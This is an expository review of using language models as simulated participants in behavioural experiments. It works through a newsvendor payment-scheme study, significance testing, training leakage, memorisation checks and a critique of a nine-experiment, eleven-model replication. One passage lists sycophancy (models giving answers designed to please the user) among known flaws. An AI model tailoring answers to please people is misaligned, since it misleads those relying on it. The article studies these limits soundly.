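# Language Models as Simulated Participants in Behavioural Experiments: What Less Variable Responses Do to Tests of Theory

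## How a language model is used as an experimental participant

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a very large amount of text and continues whatever text a user gives it. Since about 2022, social scientists have been using these models in place of people in surveys and experiments. They give the model the instructions a human subject would read, ask for a response and analyse it as data. A model used this way is called a simulated participant. Researchers compare its responses with data from people, called the human benchmark.

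Researchers in operations management, the study of how firms order stock, forecast demand, run queues and buy from suppliers, also use language models as participants. The field's experiments suit this use fairly well because participants in many of them only have to give a number, and other laboratories have repeated several of them with people.

### The experiment with people

In a behavioural experiment, a researcher places people in two or more conditions that differ in one chosen respect and records an outcome. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the researcher can attribute a difference in the outcome to the condition. The treatment effect is the difference between the average outcomes in two conditions, in the outcome's own units. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hypothesis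 from the theory behind it. A hypothesis is a regularity expected in a population, such as a higher average response under one condition than another. A theory is a set of propositions about the hidden processes that would produce that regularity.

Operations researchers run experiments because managers and customers don't always behave as rationally as planning models assume, so a policy that is optimal on paper can perform badly. In a laboratory, researchers can control demand, prices and information, which no working firm would let them do. They have studied how strongly forecasters react to the latest sales figure, whether customers take a long queue as a sign of a good product, and how the number of bidders affects the reserve price sellers set. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated ten prominent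 experiments of this kind with people at multiple locations.

One of the ten is an ordering task from *The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions* (Chen, Kök and Tong, 2013). It is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand and cannot keep unsold stock. Each participant sold "widgets", represented by poker chips, for 25 rounds, and each widget cost $1 and sold for $2 in play money. Demand was the sum of three dice, so it ranged from 3 to 18 and averaged 10.5. The most profitable order is 10 or 11.

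The conditions differed only in when money changed hands. Under "own financing", the participant paid $1 for each widget when ordering it and received $2 for each one sold. Under "customer financing", the participant received $1 for each widget when ordering it and paid back $2 for each one left over. Someone who orders 10 widgets and sells 8 makes $6 either way, which is $16 minus $10 under own financing and $10 minus $4 under customer financing.

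Since the profit is identical, a participant who maximises expected profit should order the same amount under both schemes. A participant who discounts later payments should order less under own financing, where the cost comes first and the revenue later. Prospective accounting, a theory about how people keep mental accounts, predicts the opposite because people largely disregard past payments, so they give too little weight to an up-front cost and order more. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern, with average orders of 11.7 under own financing and 9.7 under customer financing.

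The size of the effect also fits the theory. The profit-maximising order covers demand with probability (price − cost) / price. That probability is 0.5 here, so the order equals the median demand. Chen and colleagues estimated that participants counted only about 70% of the up-front cost. Counting the cost as 70 cents a widget raises the probability to (2 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.65, and a normal approximation to the total of the three dice then gives an order of about 11.6.

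The researchers never randomly assigned people between own and customer financing. They split 57 people between own financing and a third scheme, in which all payments came after the sale, and later split another 42 between this third scheme and customer financing. They pooled the data after finding no significant difference between the two groups that used the third scheme.

### The statistics, with one set of numbers

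*Replication Report for "The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions"* (Leider and Keppler, 2023) gives the original results for the two conditions. The last column can be calculated from the other columns.

| Condition | Participants | Mean order | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own financing | 29 | 11.728 | 1.392 | 0.258 |
| Customer financing | 21 | 9.749 | 1.058 | 0.231 |

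Each person counts once, as the average of their 25 orders, because orders from the same person are not independent. The mean is the average across people. The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the mean of their group. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, and it estimates how much the mean would shift from one group of that size to another.

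The treatment effect is 11.728 − 9.749 = 1.979 widgets. To test it, researchers compare it with its standard error. The two groups have a combined ("pooled") standard deviation of 1.264, so the standard error of the difference is 1.264 × √(1/29 + 1/21) = 0.362, and the effect is 5.5 times as large. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the payment scheme had no effect, which is about 1.6 in a million here. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or below a stricter threshold such as 0.01. If the p-value is not below the threshold, they call it a null result.

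The standardised effect size, or Cohen's d, is the treatment effect divided by the spread. Here it is 1.979 / 1.264 = 1.57, which is very large for behavioural research. Statistical sensitivity, usually called power, is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. It rises with the number of participants and the standardised effect size. Leider and Keppler calculated that 15 participants would be enough for 90% power if the original effect was accurate.

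They recruited more people than that, and their first attempt still gave a null result. In an online run with 52 people at the University of Michigan, the treatment effect was 0.899 widgets, with a p-value of 0.075. An in-person run at the same university then gave an effect of 1.128 widgets, with a p-value just under 0.01. Human data on a real effect can easily be inconclusive, in good part because people differ so much.

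### The simulated version, step by step

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, rebuilt nine of the ten experiments for language models. They left out the tenth because it measured the speed of physical movements. They tested eleven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA and Qwen. These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, but the procedure has changed little.

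The first step is to write a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt for the widget task tells the model that it owns a business that sells widgets for 25 days. It then gives the starting balance of $100, describes the cost, the price and the three dice, and ends with the objective of having as many dollars as possible after day 25. Zhang and colleagues kept close to the original instructions and left out anything that might steer the model towards a known human bias. However, they added a warning that an order above 18 is bound to lose money (strictly, only the units beyond 18 are) and a request to think twice before each order. In the human experiment, participants were asked for the highest possible demand in a comprehension question at the end.

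The second step is to give the model a memory, because it retains nothing from one request to the next. After each day, a program adds that day's order, demand, sales, leftovers and new balance to the prompt, so the prompt for day 25 contains records of the previous 24 days. If the model orders q widgets and the dice give a demand of D, the day's profit is 2 × min(q, D) − q.

The model then generates a reply, as Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out of One, Many*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a random draw picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. For example, "home" is likely and "bananas" unlikely after "Can you come", but the reverse is true after "Can you eat".

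A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives an order of 10 a probability of 60%, 11 a probability of 30% and 12 a probability of 10%. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Some newer models instead have a "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had to vary reasoning effort for some models and temperature for others.

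Next, a program extracts the number. The widget prompt limits the reply to 300 words and includes an instruction to put three hash signs in front of the order so that the program can find it. Because some replies are unusable, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) recommends rewording a prompt until nearly all replies are valid, and only then looking at the outcomes. Otherwise a researcher could keep adjusting the wording until the desired result appears.

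The last step is to repeat the procedure with more simulated participants. Zhang and colleagues ran 25 in each condition, 1,250 orders in all, and told none of them about the others. They then tested the simulated orders statistically as if people had made them. GPT-4's averages, 11.4 and 9.9, were close to the human averages.

A simulated participant handles no poker chips and earns no money, whereas the Duke students earned between $7 and $13. The missing chips may not matter much for this task. In a second study, Chen and colleagues moved all payments to the end of the round, so that the two conditions differed only in how the schemes were described, and the gap between them was again about 2 widgets. The effect of the missing money is harder to assess because every version of the human experiment paid its participants.

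The 29 students differ in temperament. The widget prompt contains no personal details, so two simulated participants in the same condition can differ only through the random draws of tokens and the dice rolls.

### Where the practice came from

Three early papers each tried a different way to restore the missing variety. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory (party, ideology, race, gender, age, income) for each respondent in several large American surveys, gave it to GPT-3 and collected answers to the same survey questions. They called the result a "silicon sample". One test compared four-word descriptions of Democrats or Republicans written by people and by GPT-3. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists.

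That success depends on easily overlooked choices about the set-up. When Cummins repeated another of the three studies in that paper with 66 defensible alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Aher and colleagues varied only the participants' names, using 1,000 combinations of a title and a surname. They called their simulations "Turing experiments", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, but a Turing experiment requires the model to simulate a whole sample of people. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock they were told to give, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of that study, so the researchers also wrote a new obedience scenario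 that could not have been in that data.

The third approach was to assign opinions and preferences to the model. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed *Homo silicus*, a model of a person that researchers can give beliefs and then observe, as a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. They asked simulated socialists, libertarians and others whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Agents on the right were more tolerant of the increase, and agents judged larger increases less fair.

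Language models appeal to researchers partly because they save money and time. In the widget experiment, a research assistant sat with each participant for about 15 minutes, or some 25 hours for the 99 people in the first study. Horton and colleagues ran their five experiments in minutes, for very little money. Models also give researchers more control. In *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024) stress that a researcher can directly change an agent's role or attitude to risk and ask for the reasons behind a decision. Because the model has no memory of its own, a researcher can also give the same agent every version of a question without revealing the manipulation, which is hardly possible with a person. Both groups nonetheless hold that findings about people need to be confirmed with human participants. Companies have been less cautious, and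 Cummins notes that Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna sell synthetic respondents to supplement or replace human ones.

It is still unclear whether newer models' responses resemble human responses closely enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, whose results were mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of building a sample with GPT 5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human reference samples.

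Even early studies found little variety in the responses. Horton and colleagues collected 100 responses to each combination of politics and price, at temperature 1, and in about half of the combinations all 100 were the same. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With their more recent models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, and the middle half of the estimates were identical.

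Simulated participants can match human averages but vary less, and the smaller spread changes the result of a significance test. If the two payment schemes had produced orders only half a widget apart, the p-value with the spread of the 50 students would be about 0.17, a null result. Halving the standard deviations without changing the averages would lower it to about 0.008. If the smaller spread is only the absence of noise, simulated participants resemble a more precise scale, and the second test is better. But people's disagreements may be part of the behaviour that the theory is about, and simulated participants who vary less would then be missing some of that behaviour.

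## Deciding what a simulated result is meant to show

Whether a smaller spread makes a simulated test better or worse depends on what the researcher wants to learn from it. A researcher might run the widget task on a language model to check whether the instructions are clear (piloting), to forecast what the next group of students will do (prediction), or to test prospective accounting without recruiting any students (replacement). The same 50 simulated participants could serve any of these uses, but the evidence needed to trust the result differs greatly between them. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) states the general rule for psychology that more ambitious claims need more evidence.

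### Piloting a study and generating hypotheses

A researcher runs a pilot to find faults in a design before paying for participants, and simulated answers can help with this even if they are wrong about people. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines the reasoning that the model generates before each answer. One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days, which mixed up exposure to such content with the ability to recognise it. Simulated participants who knew a lot about AI answered "often", while those who knew little answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise the content.

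A question that allows several incompatible readings is defective, whether a person or a model came up with the readings. This use therefore needs evidence that the faults are real and that researchers would otherwise miss them. When Hazra and colleagues compared their tool with pilot studies on human participants, the tool produced more new criticisms, and better ones, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful.

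Simulations can also help researchers choose which experiments to run. Researchers try many designs on a model and then test only the promising ones with people, an approach Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate. This is attractive because a broad theory allows many specific hypotheses, few of which are true, and small pilot studies with people easily produce false effects.

The benefit of screening depends on how often the model shows an effect that people don't. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate designs have a real effect on people, and that the simulation picks out 8 of those 10 but also 45 of the other 90. Of the 53 designs that go forward, 15% have a real effect, compared with 10% of the original 100. The researcher avoids running 47 human experiments but misses two real effects. The gain shrinks as false alarms increase, and language models often produce significant effects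 where people show none. Many effects in the social sciences are also small, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so a slight bias in the model can obscure them. Hullman and colleagues cite a set of four simulated experiments in which the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 causal effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

### Predicting a human result

A prediction makes a stronger claim, but a later human experiment can refute it. To trust a prediction, a researcher needs a record of the model's forecasts of results it cannot have seen, and a comparison with simpler forecasting methods. Such records are rare. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, reviewed 53 studies and found three that used new data the model could not have seen.

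Only one of the three studies, by Hewitt and colleagues, also asked people to make the forecasts. GPT-4 scored 91%, laypeople 84% and GPT-3.5 82% on a correlation measure that adjusts for measurement error, so much of a high score may come from effects that most people could guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study did not separately report the results that people found hard to predict, which matter most for discovery. They encourage researchers to publish simulated predictions, along with forecasts by human experts, before collecting the human data.

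In *General Social Agents* (2025), Manning and Horton, two of the economists behind *Homo silicus*, ran a harder test. They based their prompts on economic theory, which might suggest describing agents as selfish, altruistic, or self-interested but fair. They kept the mix of prompts that best predicted existing human data, then used it to predict how newly recruited people would play four new games. The selected prompts predicted the new choices far better than ordinary prompts did, and in some games better than the most relevant earlier human data did.

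### Replacing people in a test of theory

Replacement needs the most evidence because no human experiment follows to catch a mistake. When the subjects are people, the reasoning runs along a chain. Prospective accounting is the theory. Applied to the widget task, it implies the hypothesis that people order more on average under own financing:

E[Y | own financing] > E[Y | customer financing]

Here Y is the order and E is the average over the population. The researcher draws a sample of people and calculates a test statistic. If the value is as large as the original 5.5 standard errors, the researcher accepts the hypothesis. The hypothesis supports the theory to the extent that it would be less likely to hold if the theory were false.

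When a language model replaces students, the test statistic describes the orders that the model would generate if the researcher ran it again. Adding simulated participants makes that description more precise but adds no information about students, so the researcher needs a separate argument that students and the model respond alike.

Confirming the hypothesis with a model also may not support the theory, because prospective accounting is about how people weigh past payments. A model might order more under own financing because its training data described the experiment, in which case it would do so whether or not the theory is true. Even without memorisation, a very different process can produce the same output. Anthis and colleagues cite the finding that a small language model does clock arithmetic using trigonometric identities, which is not how people learn to tell the time. For claims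 about mental processes, Lin therefore asks for evidence that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones, as well as evidence that the answers match.

### From one experiment to the next

Researchers often check a model against people in one experiment and then trust it on related ones, an approach Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate. One team found that GPT models reproduced human patterns in trust games and concluded that researchers could use them to study human trust more broadly. Another said its model could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

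Success on one task is weaker evidence of general ability in a language model than in a person. Someone who can calculate (9/5)x + 32 can also calculate (7/5)x + 31, but Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite a model that reliably solved the first and failed at the second. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is presumably common in training data. Current models can handle such calculations, but success on one set of tasks can still depend on shortcuts that fail on the next. Ludwig and colleagues also describe a model trained on New York taxi routes that accurately predicted the next turn, although the street map implied by its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan.

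Henning and Camerer (2026), who both support simulation, report a case closer to operations management in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*. They describe a laboratory market in which human traders often push the price of an asset to about three times its fundamental value before it crashes. Six language models received the same instructions as the human traders, but they mostly traded near the fundamental value, and none reproduced the size or the course of the human bubble. Good agreement on the widget task would not have predicted this result.

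### Two conditions for plain substitution

Ludwig and colleagues identify two conditions that must hold for a researcher to use a model's uncorrected responses in place of human ones. They treat the model as a black box, so the conditions apply to any model, however it works inside.

The first is that there is no training leakage, meaning no overlap between the model's training data and the material on which the researcher checks it. For any text s, let C = 1 if the researcher uses it in the study and T = 1 if it was in the training data. Hullman and colleagues give a strict version for experiments:

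Pr(T = 1 and C = 1) = 0 for every text s

If this fails, the model's accuracy on the experiments that the researcher checked will tend to overstate its accuracy on new ones.

The original condition is somewhat weaker. It allows overlap as long as the researcher's choice of a text carries no information about whether the text was in the training data, so that Pr(T = 1 | C = 1) = Pr(T = 1). Drawing experiments at random from a complete list meets this condition, even if the model has memorised some of them. Manning and Horton defined a large set of games and drew their test cases from it at random. Researchers who simulate classic experiments violate the condition, because they are more likely to choose famous studies, which are also more likely to appear in the training data.

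The other condition concerns the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate. Statisticians define many such quantities by a moment condition, an equation in which some population average is zero at the correct value. The mean order μ, for instance, is the value at which the average of Y − μ is zero. Write g for the expression inside the average, θ for the quantity to be estimated, and X for everything that goes into a response (the instructions, the condition and any personal details). V(X) is the expected human response to X and V̂(X) the expected simulated one. The condition is then:

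E[g(V̂(X), X; θ)] = E[g(V(X), X; θ)] for every value of θ

Replacing people with a model must not change any population average that the analysis depends on. The model can still be wrong about individual people. If a researcher wants only the treatment effect, an error that is the same in both conditions does not matter. For example, a model that orders half a widget too many under both payment schemes still gives the right difference between them.

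Both requirements are hard to meet. To rule out leakage, a researcher can use a model whose developers have published its training data, or one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) were public before anyone wrote the experiment, but the models that imitate people best are usually closed. To establish the moment condition, the researcher would need to know how the model's error differs between the two experimental conditions, which requires human responses in both. Hullman and colleagues remark that anyone who knew this would not need the simulation. A researcher can use a modest human sample to estimate the error and remove it, and Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated subjects can amplify such a sample but cannot fully replace it.

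### Small errors that line up with the treatment

It is tempting to think that a model with small errors must give a nearly correct treatment effect. Hullman and colleagues show why this is wrong with an example about donations and political affiliation, and the same algebra applies to the widget task. Let Z = 1 under own financing and Z = 0 under customer financing, with half of the participants in each. The simulated order is Ŷ = Y + ε, where ε is the model's error. Suppose the error averages +δ/2 under own financing and −δ/2 under customer financing, so that it averages zero overall. In a large sample, the estimated treatment effect is the true effect β plus a bias:

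β + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

The covariance is ½ × δ/2 = δ/4 and the variance of Z is 1/4, so the estimate is β + δ.

With δ = 0.5, the simulated orders are off by a quarter of a widget in each condition, or about 2% of a typical order. Because the errors run in opposite directions, the payment scheme would appear to change orders by half a widget even if it had no effect on people. Simulating more participants makes this false effect more likely to be statistically significant. If the simulated orders varied as much as the original students' orders, the false effect would be 1.4 standard errors with 25 simulated participants per condition and 8.8 with 1,000.

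GPT-4's results on the widget task show how errors like these combine. Its average order was about 0.33 widgets below the human average under own financing and about 0.15 above it under customer financing. Because the two errors go in opposite directions, its treatment effect is 1.5 widgets instead of the human 1.98, about a quarter too small. Some or all of that shortfall could be chance, since the human effect has a standard error of 0.36.

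In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami and colleagues studied the same problem in text analysis, where researchers have a language model label documents and then run a regression on the labels. In their simulated demonstration, 90% of the labels were correct. Hullman and colleagues report that the estimate was still off by roughly 30%, and that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

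A model can predict 90% of people's answers correctly and still miss the difference between two conditions. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in one condition would say yes to a question, and 40 of 100 in another. The model wrongly predicts "no" for 10 of the 60 people who would say yes in the first condition, and "yes" for 10 of the 60 who would say no in the second. It is right about 90 people in each condition, but it predicts 50 yes answers in both, so the 20-point effect disappears.

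Without human data, a researcher cannot tell whether something like this has happened. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine different prompts, and then estimated how the labels related to stock returns. The estimates differed in size and even in sign depending on the model and prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, likewise warn that the choice of model and prompt introduces errors that carry over into later analyses.

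### Memorised experiments

Published accounts of a famous experiment usually include its result, so a model may repeat the result instead of responding to the situation. Researchers who validate simulations rarely check for this, although several tests exist.

The most direct test of whether a text was in a model's training data is to give the model the first half and ask for the rest. When Ludwig and colleagues did this with descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything after the date of the bill only lowered the number to 330. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, but a model that fails the test may still have learned a finding without its wording.

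Other tests check whether a model already knows the study. *CogGym* (2026) showed models anonymised materials from 175 experiments and asked for the title, authors and year of each paper. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, but not its data, and asked for the effect size. It flagged any answer within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d. For the widget experiment, where d is 1.57, that would be any answer from 1.52 to 1.62.

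Well-known questionnaires call for particular caution. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires and found that the models could recall the items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

A memorisation test also needs a comparison with material that the model cannot have seen. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Luna could pick out the original wording of 200 published descriptions of places from among altered versions. The model gave the original the highest probability in 47.2% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The rate was the same for 200 unpublished descriptions, so the model was probably favouring the style of unaltered text rather than recalling the originals.

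The safest check is a new experiment, such as the obedience scenario that Aher and colleagues wrote. An easier one is to change the numbers in an old experiment so that the theory implies a different answer. If each widget cost $1.50 instead of $1, the most profitable order would fall to 8, while someone who counted only 70% of the up-front cost would order 10. A model that had only learned that people order nearly 12 under own financing would give neither answer. Researchers would still have to run the changed game with people to learn how they respond.

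### The case for wider use

Supporters of simulation accept many of these limits and expect researchers to overcome them. Anthis and colleagues list five problems: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular social groups, sycophancy (answers designed to please the user), answers that look human but are produced by processes unlike human ones, and poor generalisation to new settings. They think all five can be addressed and note that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the available methods.

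The best examples that Anthis and colleagues give use much richer information than the widget prompt. One team gave a model long interviews with 1,052 people, and the resulting agents predicted each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Another team fine-tuned a model on data from 160 experiments, and it outperformed existing cognitive models. For now, though, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for pilots and exploratory studies, where a false lead does less harm.

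Another group found that models' moral judgements were more sensitive than people's to small changes in wording, and called the models fundamentally unreliable. Henning and Camerer described this pessimism as "a myopic mistake", arguing that researchers fix such flaws within months or years.

In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, receives that amount, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. In June 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while the median human choice was 17. Less than three months later, Manning and Horton showed that models given prompts based on theory could predict human play in the same kind of game.

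This speed is impressive, but it is a much better reason to use models to predict human behaviour than to replace human participants. In each case, researchers used human data to find the flaw and to confirm that the repair had worked. A more capable model is not necessarily more humanlike either, since the simulated traders went wrong by being too rational. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims to conditions that a simulation can capture. For example, a finding that simulated teams don't benefit from diversity may not apply to teams with extremely biased members, because the model may fail to reproduce such people.

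The disagreement matters most for experiments that nobody can run with people. Henning and Camerer suggest simulating how ancient Athenians bargained, or how traders would behave over 1,000 periods, neither of which has a human benchmark. Anthis and colleagues propose testing individual components of such a simulation with people, to give the simulation partial support. For the 1,000-period market, a natural component is a 30-period market. Human data exist for markets of that length, and the six models, without further tuning, failed to produce the bubble that human traders produce.

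## Checking agreement on directions and averages

Researchers usually start checking simulated participants by comparing their averages with those of people. The simplest form of this check, called hypothesis-level replication, tests whether the simulation gives the same direction and statistical significance as the human study. A stricter form also compares the sizes of the averages and treatment effects. Zhang and colleagues ran the simple check on nine operations experiments, and their appendix has enough figures to attempt the stricter one for several of them.

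### Nine experiments and eleven models

Their human benchmark is the project reported in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*. Its eight researchers asked colleagues to vote on which papers they most wanted to see repeated. They took the top two in each of five areas (inventory, supply chain contracts, queueing, forecasting and sourcing) and ran each experiment at two sites. Simchi-Levi (2023), writing as editor-in-chief of the journal that had published all ten papers, reported the outcome in *Improving Credibility of Scientific Findings Requires Reproducibility and Replicability*. Six replicated at both sites, two at only one site and two at neither. Zhang and colleagues are too generous when they describe the human results as consistent across sites and in line with the originals.

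To pass, a model had to produce an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.01, while the human project used 0.05. If a paper had two hypotheses, the model had to pass both.

| Experiment | Effect to reproduce | Agents interacting | Models that passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Overreaction to errors in stable markets, underreaction in unstable ones | 1 | 11 |
| Forecast sharing | Manufacturers' messages reflect their private forecasts, and suppliers act on them | 2 | 10 |
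| High- and low-profit products | Orders too low for the first, too high for the second | 1 | 9 |
| Payment schemes (the widget task) | Larger orders under own financing | 1 | 7 |
| Reserve prices | Higher reserve prices with more bidders | 1 | 5 |
| Auction feedback | Lower bids when bidders also learn how much they overpaid | 1 | 5 |
| Contract framing | Higher joint profit with a quantity discount than with a fixed fee | 2 | 5 |
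| Beer Distribution Game | Steadier orders when firms share inventory data | 4 | 2 |
| Queueing | Customers treat the wait as a sign of quality | 4 | 0 |

Qwen-72B and Qwen-32B did best, each passing seven of nine tests (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and LLaMA-70B passed six, and LLaMA-3B passed only one. In all, the models passed 54 of 99 tests. These counts come from the paper's main table, which its appendix contradicts in places. For contract framing, the main table lists five models as passing, but the appendix lists eight.

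Zhang and colleagues conclude that experiments with a single decision maker are easier to reproduce (a 67% pass rate) than those with several interacting agents (39%). However, the pass rate is 68% for the two experiments with two agents and 9% for the two with four agents. Interaction itself therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle, though with so few experiments it is hard to say whether the number of agents is the cause.

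### When people fail the test

Contract framing was one of the two experiments that failed to replicate with people at both sites. A manufacturer offers a retailer either a wholesale price plus a fixed fee, or a quantity discount, where the unit price falls as the retailer buys more. The two offers can be equivalent, since Q units at a unit price of x + y/Q cost xQ + y in total, the same as a wholesale price of x plus a fixed fee of y. In the original study, the two firms together earned 76.4% of the maximum possible profit under the quantity discount and 69.5% under the fixed fee (p = 0.047).

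*Replication Report for "Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) found no significant difference at either site. The figures were 63.2% and 63.6% with 263 participants at Dallas, and 75.4% and 70.7% with 120 at Michigan. In *Author Response to Replication of Ho and Zhang (2008)*, Ho and Zhang (2022) replied to an earlier version of the replication report that their main results had replicated. The contract terms did change as in the original, with lower wholesale prices and higher fixed fees under the quantity discount.

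Five models nonetheless count as replicating the effect on joint profit, by a threshold that the original study would not have met. Their results match the published article more closely than later participants' results did.

The models that failed did not behave more like people as a result. Qwen-7B's simulated retailers rejected every contract, so joint profit was zero under both framings. The Dallas sample also gave a null result, but the students there accepted more than 70% of offers. GPT-4o mini's average wholesale price rose from 4.18 to 6.45 under the quantity discount, whereas the average fell in all three human samples.

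The auction experiment has a similar problem. Participants bid against two computerised opponents, and the winner pays their own bid. All participants learn when they missed a profitable chance to win. In one condition they also learn how far their winning bids exceeded the second-highest bid, which should make them bid less. In *Replication Report for “Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions”*, Long and Tong (2023) ran this experiment online and in person at two universities. Bids were lower in that condition in all four runs, but the p-values were 0.216, 0.115, 0.120 and 0.045. The original study's p-value was 0.0103, so no human sample, including the original, met the 0.01 standard.

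Human participants in the Beer Distribution Game would not have met this threshold, since Katok and Hyndman (2023) obtained p-values of 0.221 and 0.048. Five models met it, and for Qwen-72B the difference was 31 standard errors. GPT-3.5, with a p-value of 0.21, counts as a failure even though its result is almost the same as that of the first human run. A perfect score on this experiment would indicate poor agreement with people.

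With a sharp threshold, one model can also pass while another that behaves almost identically fails. In the reserve-price experiment, GPT-4 raised its reserve price by 0.60 for each additional bidder and GPT-3.5 raised it by 0.57, but only GPT-4 passed. GPT-3.5 failed because its prices for seven and ten bidders did not differ significantly.

### Tests that a constant answer can pass

Some of the nine hypotheses are very easy to satisfy. One comes from a newsvendor experiment in which demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300 and each unit sells for 12 francs. A high-profit unit costs 3 francs, so the best order covers demand with probability (12 − 3)/12 = 0.75, which is 225 units. A low-profit unit costs 9 francs, and the best order is 75. People order more when the profit is high, but the difference between their two orders is smaller than it should be. *Replication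 Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) gives the human averages for the original study and two replications.

| | High-profit order | Low-profit order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People, three samples | 177–196 | 131–135 | 42–65 |
| Qwen-72B | 175 | 150 | 26 |
| LLaMA-70B | 164 | 150 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 184 | 171 | 13 |
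| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 110 | 7 |
| Qwen-32B | 150 | 146 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 144 | 3 |

All six models pass, because the test only requires an average order below 225 units for one product and above 75 for the other. A program that always ordered about 150 units, regardless of cost, would also pass. GPT-3.5 comes close to doing this, since people responded to the product's cost 16 to 25 times as strongly as it did.

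Here the models were mostly less rational than people, meaning further from the optimal decision. For the low-profit product, five of the six models in the table ordered further from the optimum of 75 than people did. But Zhang and colleagues write that the models were on average more rational than people in single-agent experiments.

The forecasting experiment, which every model passed, has the same weakness. Demand in each period is an underlying level plus a temporary shock, and the level itself can shift permanently from one period to the next. Write n for the standard deviation of the temporary shocks and c for that of the permanent ones. A forecaster who sees demand D after a forecast F can update it by the rule

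new forecast = F + α(D − F)

where the smoothing factor α is the share of the last error that goes into the next forecast. The best value depends on the ratio W = c²/n²:

α* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

In the stable market c is 0, so every error is noise and the best α is 0. In the unstable market c is 40 and n is 10, so W is 16 and the best α is 0.94. The hypothesis is that people's α is above 0 in the stable market and below 0.94 in the unstable one. A forecaster who ignored the difference between the markets and used an α of 0.5 in both would satisfy this hypothesis.

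Zhang and colleagues give the human figures as 0.59 and 0.89, but Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, give much lower values for the original study and both replications.

| | Stable market | Unstable market |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People, according to Zhang and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| People, three samples in Katok and Hyndman | 0.29–0.39 | 0.70–0.79 |
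| LLaMA-70B | 0.358 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.403 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 |

Whether LLaMA-70B matches human behaviour depends on the benchmark. It reacts too weakly in both markets when compared with the first pair of figures, but falls within the human range in both when compared with the second. The replication report is probably the safer source because it gives the full regressions with standard errors.

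GPT-4 reacts too weakly compared with both people and the best response. If demand in the unstable market came in 40 units above the forecast, GPT-4 would raise its next forecast by about 13 units. People would raise theirs by 28 to 32 units, based on Katok and Hyndman's figures, and the best response would be to raise it by 38.

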